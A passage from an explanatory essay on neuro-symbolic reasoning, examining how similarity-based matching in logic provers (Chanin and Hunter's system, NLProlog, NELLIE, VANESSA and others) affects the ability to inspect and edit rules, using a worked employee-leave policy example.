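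0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.894,

which gives a score of about 0.947. The match passes the threshold of 0.925, and the rule now applies to a cousin who is not crying.

The merged node is also harder to read. Its label is just "MERGE", so readers have to go back to the original tree to find out what it stands for. Even then, the average does not record how much each word contributed to a match or how the words were related. Someone who edits the condition about crying can no longer expect it to act as a separate requirement.

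Chanin and Hunter forbid some merges that would change the meaning too much. In "He sees a man who is not small", a merge cannot absorb the word "not", and in "The boy wants the girl to believe him", it cannot break the link between "him" and "the boy". Partly because of these limits, there are often few or no possible merges, and the median number of alternative trees is one for both rules and situations.

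### What the experiment measured

Chanin and Hunter tested the system on 10,000 randomly chosen rules, each paired with the situation that had inspired it. The system should prove the rule's verdict from that situation. For negative examples, they paired situations with other randomly chosen rules, whose verdicts the system should not prove. They measured *precision*, the share of the system's matches that were correct, and *recall*, the share of correct pairs that it matched.

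Raising the similarity threshold increased precision and lowered recall. Allowing larger merges raised recall considerably, up to six nodes per merge, with little effect on precision.

They also grouped the pairs by *collapsibility*, which measures how far merging can shrink a tree:

collapsibility = 1 − (nodes in the smallest version − 1) / (nodes in the largest version − 1).

A seven-node tree that can shrink to three nodes has a collapsibility score of 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Each pair gets the lower of its two sentences' scores. When little merging was possible, recall was very low because most rules and situations had different structures. Recall rose sharply with collapsibility and overtook precision at about 80%. At very high collapsibility, precision fell slightly, which Chanin and Hunter attribute to excessive averaging.

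Sentences that collapse easily may also be easier to match because they contain fewer negations and cross-references. But recall also rose with more merging in the merge-size experiment, which varied only how much merging the system allowed. Better recall therefore came largely from replacing readable structure with averaged vectors. In the limit, merging reduces each sentence to one vector and the proof to one comparison. Chanin and Hunter did not compare their system with a method that only measures the similarity of the two sentences, so the results do not show how much the logic contributes.

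Randomly chosen rules are easy to reject, so the stable precision is less reassuring than it looks. One of the paper's examples pairs a rule about birthday gifts with a situation about being friends with an ex's sister. When Forbes and colleagues had people rate the relevance of rules from 1 to 3, random rules averaged about 1.2, while rules taken from the most similar situation averaged 2.0. Rules from similar situations would make a harder test, as would a rule that differs from the situation in one important condition, such as "It's fine to hang up on a scammer". Random pairs rarely test whether merging has dropped a condition like "crying".

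Some of the positive examples are doubtful too. The workers wrote rules inspired by a situation, and Forbes and colleagues note that a rule may concern an action that is hypothetical or explicitly not happening. Two of the four sample pairs that Chanin and Hunter print are like this. One pairs the rule that people are expected to buy Christmas presents for the children in their lives with the situation "not buying my roommate's kids Christmas presents this year". The conversion program preserves such negations. In an example from PyPI's *AMR Logic Converter* page, a boy who is not giggling becomes boy(x) ∧ ¬(ARG0(e, x) ∧ giggle(e)). A correct prover should therefore fail to show that the rule's condition holds, which the experiment would count as a miss. If the system did find a proof, it would have approved of a purchase that never took place, and the experiment would count that as a success.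 The test thus measures whether a rule is relevant to a situation, not whether its verdict follows.

Chanin and Hunter argue for reasoning that people can debug and edit, but they didn't test whether people can do either with their system. For debugging, they could have asked people to find the cause of wrong verdicts with and without the proofs. For editing, they could have changed or deleted rules and checked whether the right verdicts changed and the others stayed the same. Their experiment could not show whether edits have only the intended effects, because it used one rule and one situation at a time. A system that used all 292,000 rules together would also need a way to choose between conflicting verdicts. Chanin and Hunter suggest combining several rules and background knowledge as future work.

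### What later systems do differently

Hunter's group kept AMR but moved the similarity matching out of the prover. *Identification of Entailment and Contradiction Relations for Natural Language Argumentation* (2024) converts the trees into propositional logic, which has no variables, and rewrites the formulas before passing them to an ordinary solver. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) extends this method to arguments with unstated premises, which a language model supplies. The system uses a fixed template to turn each atom back into a short phrase, then compares the phrases instead of averaging vectors. For example, "tiger move" and "tiger walk" have a similarity of 0.85, above the threshold of 0.6, so the system replaces both with the same letter. A second neural model checks for contradictions, such as walking and sleeping,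 which addresses the problem with antonyms that Chanin and Hunter had acknowledged. The solver then needs only exact matches, and a person can read the list of phrases that the system treated as the same.

Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, leave the translated formulas unchanged and write each link between two atoms as a separate clause with a weight. If a neural model is 88% confident that one atom implies another, the solver adds a penalty of 88 for breaking that link. When several links are possible, the system evaluates different combinations and averages the results. On five tasks of choosing between two candidate statements, this raised accuracy by 3 to 31 percentage points compared with using only the most confident links. Much of the gain came from breaking ties; when ties received half credit, the gain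 was 0.5 to 6 points. The trace lists the formulas, the links and their effect on the score, so a person can tell the translation of the text from the links the neural model added.

Other researchers combine a translator with an exact solver instead of using soft matching. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about rules, describes this design as common. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) applies it to ethical arguments, using the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. If Isabelle/HOL finds no proof, the language model that translated the argument receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

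Their logic also represents obligation and permission directly. In one version, being obliged to do something automatically implies being permitted to do it, whereas GOOD and BAD in Chanin and Hunter's formulas are unrelated symbols unless someone adds a rule connecting them. With this version, GPT-4o reached a provable explanation in 77.67% of 103 cases, more than with ordinary first-order logic, though this figure does not measure whether the translations were faithful.

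Another alternative is to reason about norms with a language model, which *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents as promising because nobody has to encode the norms in logic first. This avoids the parsing and matching problems, but it also leaves no rule that a person could read and change from BAD to not BAD, as they could in Chanin and Hunter's system.

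## What similarity matching does to inspection and editing

A person can change a verdict in Chanin and Hunter's formulas from BAD to not BAD, but can't tell from the formula alone which situations the rule will cover, because that also depends on the vectors used for matching. Every prover with soft unification has this limitation. It weakens the first premise of the argument for logical forms, because the system computes its answers from both the formulas and thousands of numbers that don't appear in them.

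Suppose F2 is removed from the leave policy example, so Ana is Leo's carer but not his parent. The company runs the policy on a soft prover with a threshold of 0.925, the value from Chanin and Hunter's experiment, and the symbols "carer" and "parent" have a similarity score of 0.93.

### A score without a reason

If the policy had never contained R2, an exact solver would refuse Ana leave. The soft prover grants it, and its trace includes this step:

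- guardian(ana, leo), by R1
  - parent(ana, leo), matched with carer(ana, leo), score 0.93

A reader can see that the conclusion depends on treating a carer as a parent, but not why the two words score 0.93. They may score high because carers and parents do similar things, or only because the words appear in similar sentences. The score is not a probability, so 0.93 does not mean that 93% of carers are parents.

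Declarative debugging still finds the fault. The officer answers that parent(ana, leo) is false and carer(ana, leo) is true, so the error must be in the match between them. The fault is harder to repair because the knowledge base has no line for the match. Raising the threshold or retraining the embeddings would change other matches too. The company could keep a list of forbidden pairs, but it would usually learn about a bad pair only after a wrong decision.

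A symbol's printed name may also differ from what its vector represents, which weakens the third premise, that symbols mean what their names suggest. In Chanin and Hunter's translation of "Mr Krupp dries himself", the formula contains the symbol "person", but that symbol's vector is the one for "Mr Krupp". A reader who sees "person" in a trace would not expect the prover to be comparing the vector for a man's name.

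### Chains of similar symbols

Sameness of meaning carries over from one pair of words to the next, but similarity does not, and a short calculation gives the worst case. The angle between two vectors u and w is at most the angle from u to a third vector v plus the angle from v to w. A threshold of 0.925 on Chanin and Hunter's scale is a cosine of 0.85, which allows an angle θ of up to 31.8°. Two matches in a row can therefore link symbols that are 63.6° apart, and three can link symbols that are 95.4° apart. The cosines follow from the standard formulas for double and triple angles:

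cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1 = 2 × 0.7225 − 1 = 0.445

cos 3θ = 4 cos³ θ − 3 cos θ = 2.4565 − 2.55 ≈ −0.09

| Matches in the chain | Largest angle between the ends | Lowest cosine between the ends | Same value rescaled to 0–1 | Proof score by the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.8° | 0.85 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 2 | 63.6° | 0.445 | 0.72 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 95.4° | −0.09 | 0.45 | 0.925 |

After three matches, the symbols at the ends can be less similar than father and invoice were in the earlier example, where the cosine was 0. The proof still scores 0.925, because its score is that of its weakest single match. The similarity falls this far only if every step turns the vector in the same direction. If each step turns at right angles to the ones before it, the cosines multiply, which gives 0.72 after two matches and 0.61 after three, both still well below 0.85.

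Two matches form a chain only when they share a symbol, so a proof can contain several matches without a chain. If a query about a legal_guardian matches the head of R1, and R1's condition parent then matches carer, no step compares legal_guardian with carer. R1, which somebody wrote on purpose, connects the two matches.

One way for this to happen is through rules that have the same predicate in the head and the body. Suppose the company's contact records contain the fact neighbour(ana, omar) and two harmless rules:

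- colleague(X, Y) implies colleague(Y, X)
- acquaintance(X, Y) implies acquaintance(Y, X)

Suppose someone asks whether friend(ana, omar) is true. The prover matches friend with colleague and gets the subgoal colleague(omar, ana). It then matches colleague with acquaintance, gets acquaintance(ana, omar), and matches that with the fact about neighbours. If each match scores 0.925, the proof also scores 0.925. A direct comparison of friend with neighbour might score 0.45, and the prover would reject it.

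In provers that compare constants by similarity, constants can form chains too. Suppose the knowledge base has no facts about Ana but contains employee(anna) and guardian(hannah, leo). To prove may_take_leave(ana) with R3, the prover can match ana with anna in one condition and with hannah in the other. The proof then combines Anna's job with Hannah's child to conclude that Ana may take leave, although these are three different women. Designers can prevent this by limiting soft matching to certain symbols. In DeepSoftLog, Maene and De Raedt let the programmer choose which terms get embeddings, and all others must match exactly.

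Multiplying the scores penalises chains, since three matches of 0.925 give a score of about 0.79. But two such matches in unrelated parts of a sound proof give about 0.86, so the same threshold would reject that proof too.

*A Transformation-based Implementation for CLP with Qualification and Proximity* (2012) notes that unification algorithms designed for transitive similarities are incomplete without transitivity, so they can also miss solutions. Suppose a query needs one colour that matches both white and black with a score of at least 0.5. White and black score 0.25 with each other, but grey scores 0.5 with each of them. An algorithm that first sets the variable to white will fail on black and never try grey. A failed query therefore doesn't show that no suitable match exists.

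### Similar words with different meanings

Even a single match can be wrong, because words used in similar ways may have different or opposite meanings. "The manager approved the request" and "The manager refused the request" differ in one word, and training on neighbouring words tends to give such opposites similar vectors. A rule that grants leave for approved requests might then apply to a refused one.

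Chanin and Hunter acknowledge that their system has no good way to deal with antonyms. For example, a rule about gifts that aren't too big should apply to a small gift, but the similarity between "big" and "small" makes the small gift look like a big one. They suggest adding formulas such as big(X) → ¬small(X) when needed, but this requires identifying the two words as opposites, and their cosine similarity does not provide that information. They did not measure how often antonyms cause errors.

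Weber and colleagues examined 55 NLProlog errors and found that 22% came from matching predicates incorrectly. In these cases, NLProlog had found the right names, but the sentence connecting them did not express the relation in the question.

Cosine similarity also has no direction. Every dog is an animal, so a rule about animals should apply to dogs, but a rule about dogs should not apply to every animal. The same problem would arise if the company introduced paternity leave:

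employee(X) and father(X, Y) imply may_take_paternity_leave(X).

Matching father with parent is correct when Ben is recorded as Mia's father and R1 requires a parent, but wrong when a woman is recorded as a parent and the new rule requires a father. The cosine is the same in both cases, so no threshold can accept one match and reject the other. NLProlog's separate embeddings for facts and rules could in principle capture the difference, but only if its training included examples of it.

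When vectors depend on context, as in Chanin and Hunter's system, "carer" may match "parent" in one sentence and not in another, so nobody can list in advance which symbols match. Chanin and Hunter did not test how much context changes the matches.

### Edits that leak

The fifth premise was that edits have the effects their editors expect. Suppose the policy does contain R2, and a clerk deletes it because the company has decided that carers should no longer get leave. With exact matching, Ana loses her leave, because R2 was in her only proof. The soft prover still grants it, because it reaches the subgoal parent(ana, leo) through R1 and matches it with carer(ana, leo). Only the score changes, from 1 to 0.93, so a clerk who sees just the decision won't notice the change.

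With exact matching, removing any one of F1, F3, R2 and R3 would be a minimal repair. With soft matching, removing R2 works only if the clerk also removes R1. Similarly, if the clerk deletes R1 but keeps R2, employees recorded only as parents still count as guardians, because parent matches carer.

Deleting facts can fail in the same way. In an example from Maene and De Raedt, an alarm goes off after an earthquake, which has a probability of 0.2, or a landslide, which has a probability of 0.1. The two words have a similarity of 0.5. If someone deletes the fact about the landslide, the prover can still derive a landslide from the earthquake, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, exactly the figure that the deleted fact had. (The paper adds that the probability of Mary calling about the alarm also stays the same. In fact it falls from 0.14 to 0.10, because both remaining proofs need the earthquake.)

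Conclusions can also change when nobody edits a rule or a fact. Suppose mentor and carer have a similarity score of 0.91. If an engineer lowers the threshold from 0.925 to 0.90 so that the system recognises more synonyms, employees who mentor a trainee start to count as carers and can take leave. The training department's rule had the same effect earlier, but now no rule mentions mentors. If the engineer raises the threshold to 0.94 instead, Ana loses the leave she had through R1. A new embedding model changes all the scores at once, and further training, which Chanin and Hunter propose as future work, can do the same.

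A company can limit this risk by keeping one version of the model and treating any change to it as an edit to the policy. If each symbol has a fixed vector, a program can find every pair that passes the threshold, add those pairs to its map of which predicates affect which, and list the conclusions a change would alter. If vectors depend on context, the program can do this only for sentences it already has.

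### Writing each match as a rule

Defenders of soft matching can reply that the matches need not stay hidden. A prover could record each one as a *bridging rule*, an explicit rule that connects two symbols, and ask a person to approve or reject it. The match that gave Ana her leave would become

carer(X, Y) implies parent(X, Y).

Written this way, the match is plainly false, and the clerk can reject it. An exact solver then works only with the approved rules.

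Similarity matching can be converted into rules. *A Fuzzy Logic Programming Environment for Managing Similarity and Truth Degrees* (2015) describes how to turn a table of similarities into rules that reproduce similarity matching. Maene and De Raedt define the meaning of DeepSoftLog programs through a similar translation. Each embedded symbol in the head of a rule becomes a variable, a new condition requires the variable to match the symbol, and a separate fact gives the probability of each possible match. They prove that soft unification on the original program gives the same results as ordinary unification on the translated one, although DeepSoftLog itself uses soft unification.

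Another translation merges similar symbols instead of linking them. In an example from *Similarity-based Reasoning in Qualified Logic Programming* (2010), the symbols c and d have a similarity of 0.9, and the translated program uses a single symbol, e, for both. Merging loses the difference between the two symbols and suits only transitive similarities. With other similarities, a chain of similar words between friend and neighbour could merge them into one symbol.

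Bridging rules remove several of the problems with soft matching. They have a direction, so the company can approve "father implies parent" and reject the reverse. A chain of true rules is harmless because implication, unlike similarity, is transitive. Once the clerk has rejected the rule from carer to parent, deleting R2 has the expected effect. A program can also trace again which predicates an edit affects.

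But the reviewer has to judge each rule as a universal statement. Someone who approves "colleague implies friend" because it is close enough brings the drift back in a form that looks more reliable. There can also be too many rules to review, since a knowledge base with 1,000 predicates has 999,000 ordered pairs, though people need to review only those that pass the threshold or occur in a proof. NLProlog's predicates are whole phrases that may never occur again, so an approved rule would rarely be reused. When vectors depend on context, a fixed rule about "run" would lose the distinction between running a race and running a company. Merged nodes have no readable name to put into a rule.

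A reviewer cannot tell why the embedding model proposed a pair, but this matters less once the reviewer has judged the rule on its merits. The pairs the model failed to propose are a bigger concern, because no reviewer sees them.

### Entailment instead of similarity

Some systems replace similarity with *textual entailment*, which holds when anyone who accepts the first of two sentences should also accept the second. A neural model trained to recognise entailment takes a premise and a hypothesis, and swapping them can change its output. "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal", but not the other way round.

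*NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) describes a Prolog engine built on this basis. Its symbols are whole English sentences, and its knowledge base holds about 9,000 science facts. NELLIE turns each option in a multiple-choice question into a statement and looks for a stored fact that entails it. If there is none, a language model proposes pairs of simpler statements that together imply the original, and NELLIE tries to prove both statements in a pair. A proof's score is the lowest confidence the entailment models assign to any of its steps, and NELLIE chooses the option with the highest-scoring proof.

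NELLIE answered 71.4% of EntailmentBank questions correctly. Entailer, an earlier system, scored at most 64.9% at the same size and 73.2% with a much larger model. Unlike NELLIE, it did not have to base its proofs on stored facts. Weir and colleagues inspected 50 of the proofs NELLIE gave for correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 left something out at one step.

NELLIE can also derive false statements from true facts. One of its proofs concludes that planting a tree will harm an ecosystem, because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can harm an ecosystem. The proof correctly moves from a category to one of its members, but it treats a statement about some human activities as a statement about all of them. Another proof derives that an object's temperature falls when heat is applied to it. The stored fact was that something cools when heat is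 transferred *from* it, but the proof switched to a different object between steps. This drift resembles the drift along a chain of similar symbols, even though each step passed the entailment check.

People can edit NELLIE's facts. When Weir and colleagues added common knowledge, such as the fact that a suit of armour is made of metal, accuracy on another set of questions rose by 11 to 12 points. But the language model generates the rules anew for each question, so a user who objects to the rule about planting trees has no stored rule to delete.

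VANESSA, described in Sadeddine and Suchanek's *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment* (2026), keeps more of the logic explicit. A conventional parser splits the text into simple logical forms made of phrases, a language model finds entailments between the phrases, and a symbolic prover does the rest of the reasoning. In the paper's example, people who like bread like chocolate or cheese, and anyone who likes eating tomatoes "hates even the idea of cheese". Lisa is a tomato lover and a fan of bread. VANESSA takes 14 lines to prove that she is fond of chocolate, and four of those lines are entailments. One of them leads from hating the idea of cheese to *not* liking cheese, whereas cosine similarity would probably have matched hating the idea of cheese with liking cheese.

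The proof tree shows deductions as green arrows and entailments as grey arrows, and the user has to check the entailments. This improves on a similarity score because a person can accept or reject a claim like "If Lisa is a fan of bread, she likes bread", but not a score like "fan of bread matches likes bread, 0.93". In both cases, the user cannot see why the model accepted the claim.

Sadeddine and Suchanek also ran VANESSA with exact phrase matching. In the table, precision is the share of its "yes" and "no" answers that were right, and recall is the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" or "no" that it got right.

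| Benchmark | Exact matching: precision / recall | Entailment by Llama 3: precision / recall | Entailment by Ministral 3: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 97.6% / 83.3% | 63.0% / 78.1% | 58.6% / 70.8% |
| PrOntoQA | 96.8% / 23.6% | 85.0% / 98.4% | 92.6% / 98.4% |
| FOLIO | 100% / 3.0% | 59.1% / 40.7% | 70.6% / 35.6% |

Entailment helped greatly on PrOntoQA but made both figures worse on ProofWriter. ProofWriter's sentences are so regular that they contain few real differences in wording for entailment to resolve, so most of the extra links were probably false. With Llama 3, more than a third of VANESSA's definite answers on ProofWriter were wrong, and each came with a proof tree. Sadeddine and Suchanek consider an entailment step usually easy to verify by hand, but they did not test whether users catch incorrect steps.

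The results can also change greatly without any edit to the rules. On LogicBench problems that combine two if-then statements with an "or", recall was 70% with Llama 3 and 20% with Ministral 3. Both are small models, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes, but replacing the model would still change conclusions in ways the formulas do not show.

### A language model as the judge of single facts

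A third approach leaves matching exact and uses the neural component to decide which atoms are true. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, ask a language model separately whether it can verify each atom and whether it can refute it. The model may do one, neither, or both. Because it may do both, the system uses a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not make every statement provable.

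Allen and colleagues prove that the logic stays sound and complete with the language model inside it. A sound proof method gives conclusions that hold whenever the premises do, whichever atoms are true. A language model that gives one fixed verdict on every atom picks out one assignment of true or false to the atoms, so the guarantee already covers it. Completeness also holds, because a store of verdicts could represent any such assignment. The argument requires the verdicts to stay the same during a proof, which the system ensures by storing each one, but it does not require them to be true. A wrong verdict leads to wrong conclusions, as a wrong fact does in any knowledge base.

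The researchers tested the verdicts on 800 question-and-answer pairs from two benchmarks, using six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. For the three larger models, asking both whether an answer was true and whether it was false, rather than only whether it was true, raised the average F1 score from 0.63 to 0.70 on one benchmark and from 0.66 to 0.74 on the other. But the models gave no clear verdict on about 41% of the pairs, and those were probably the harder ones, so much of the gain may come from skipping them. The models both verified and refuted the same answer in about 30% of cases.

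For a demonstration, Allen and colleagues wrote 228 statements about medicines, including deliberately false rules such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". The system derived 712 further facts and had GPT-4o judge them. It found 92 conflicts between the rules and GPT-4o, including all 25 cases in which a rule implied that an opioid was not addictive. The system kept reasoning despite the conflicts, and a person could see which conclusions were in dispute. This helps with debugging because a solver alone cannot detect a false rule that contradicts nothing else. Allen and colleagues leave a full analysis of errors to future work, so the demonstration does not show how many false facts GPT-4o would miss.

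The method makes the names of symbols matter again. The model can judge Nonaddictive(valium) from the words, but it can't judge Addictive(compound7) because it has no information about compound7. Nor could it judge carer(ana, leo) without information about Ana. Allen and colleagues suggest including relevant documents or facts in the prompt, which could let the model conclude father(ben, mia) from dad(ben, mia). The system would then tolerate some differences in wording again, but users would again have to trust an unexplained judgment.

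Here too, deleting a rule may not remove the conclusions it supported. If someone deletes the rule that benzodiazepines are sedatives, the model can still verify Sedative(valium) from its own knowledge. A clerk can at least find this verdict in the store. But Allen and colleagues acknowledge, in a cover letter for a longer version of the paper, that different sessions might produce different verdicts. A conclusion may therefore change after the system clears its store, even if the rules stay the same.

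### What exact matching misses

A company could avoid all these problems by requiring symbols to be identical, but then its system would again fail to infer from dad(ben, mia) that Ben is a guardian. With exact matching, VANESSA found only 3% of the definite answers on FOLIO, whose sentences people wrote in varied English. On LogicBench it proved nothing and answered "unknown" every time.

In practice, a system with exact matching needs a translator that maps different wordings to a fixed list of predicates, for example by writing father(ben, mia) for "Ben is Mia's dad". The translator does the matching that a soft prover would do during the proof, and the reasons for each match are no easier to read. But it does so before any rule applies, and it produces a formula that a person can compare with the sentence. Later edits to the rules then affect only the predicates they name and whatever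 follows from those.

Exact matching mostly causes wrong refusals, which leave no proof to examine. Soft matching tends to add wrong approvals, which come with a plausible proof. If the company wrongly refuses Ben leave, he will probably complain, and someone can then add the missing rule. But an employee who gets leave because "mentor" resembles "carer" has no reason to report the mistake.
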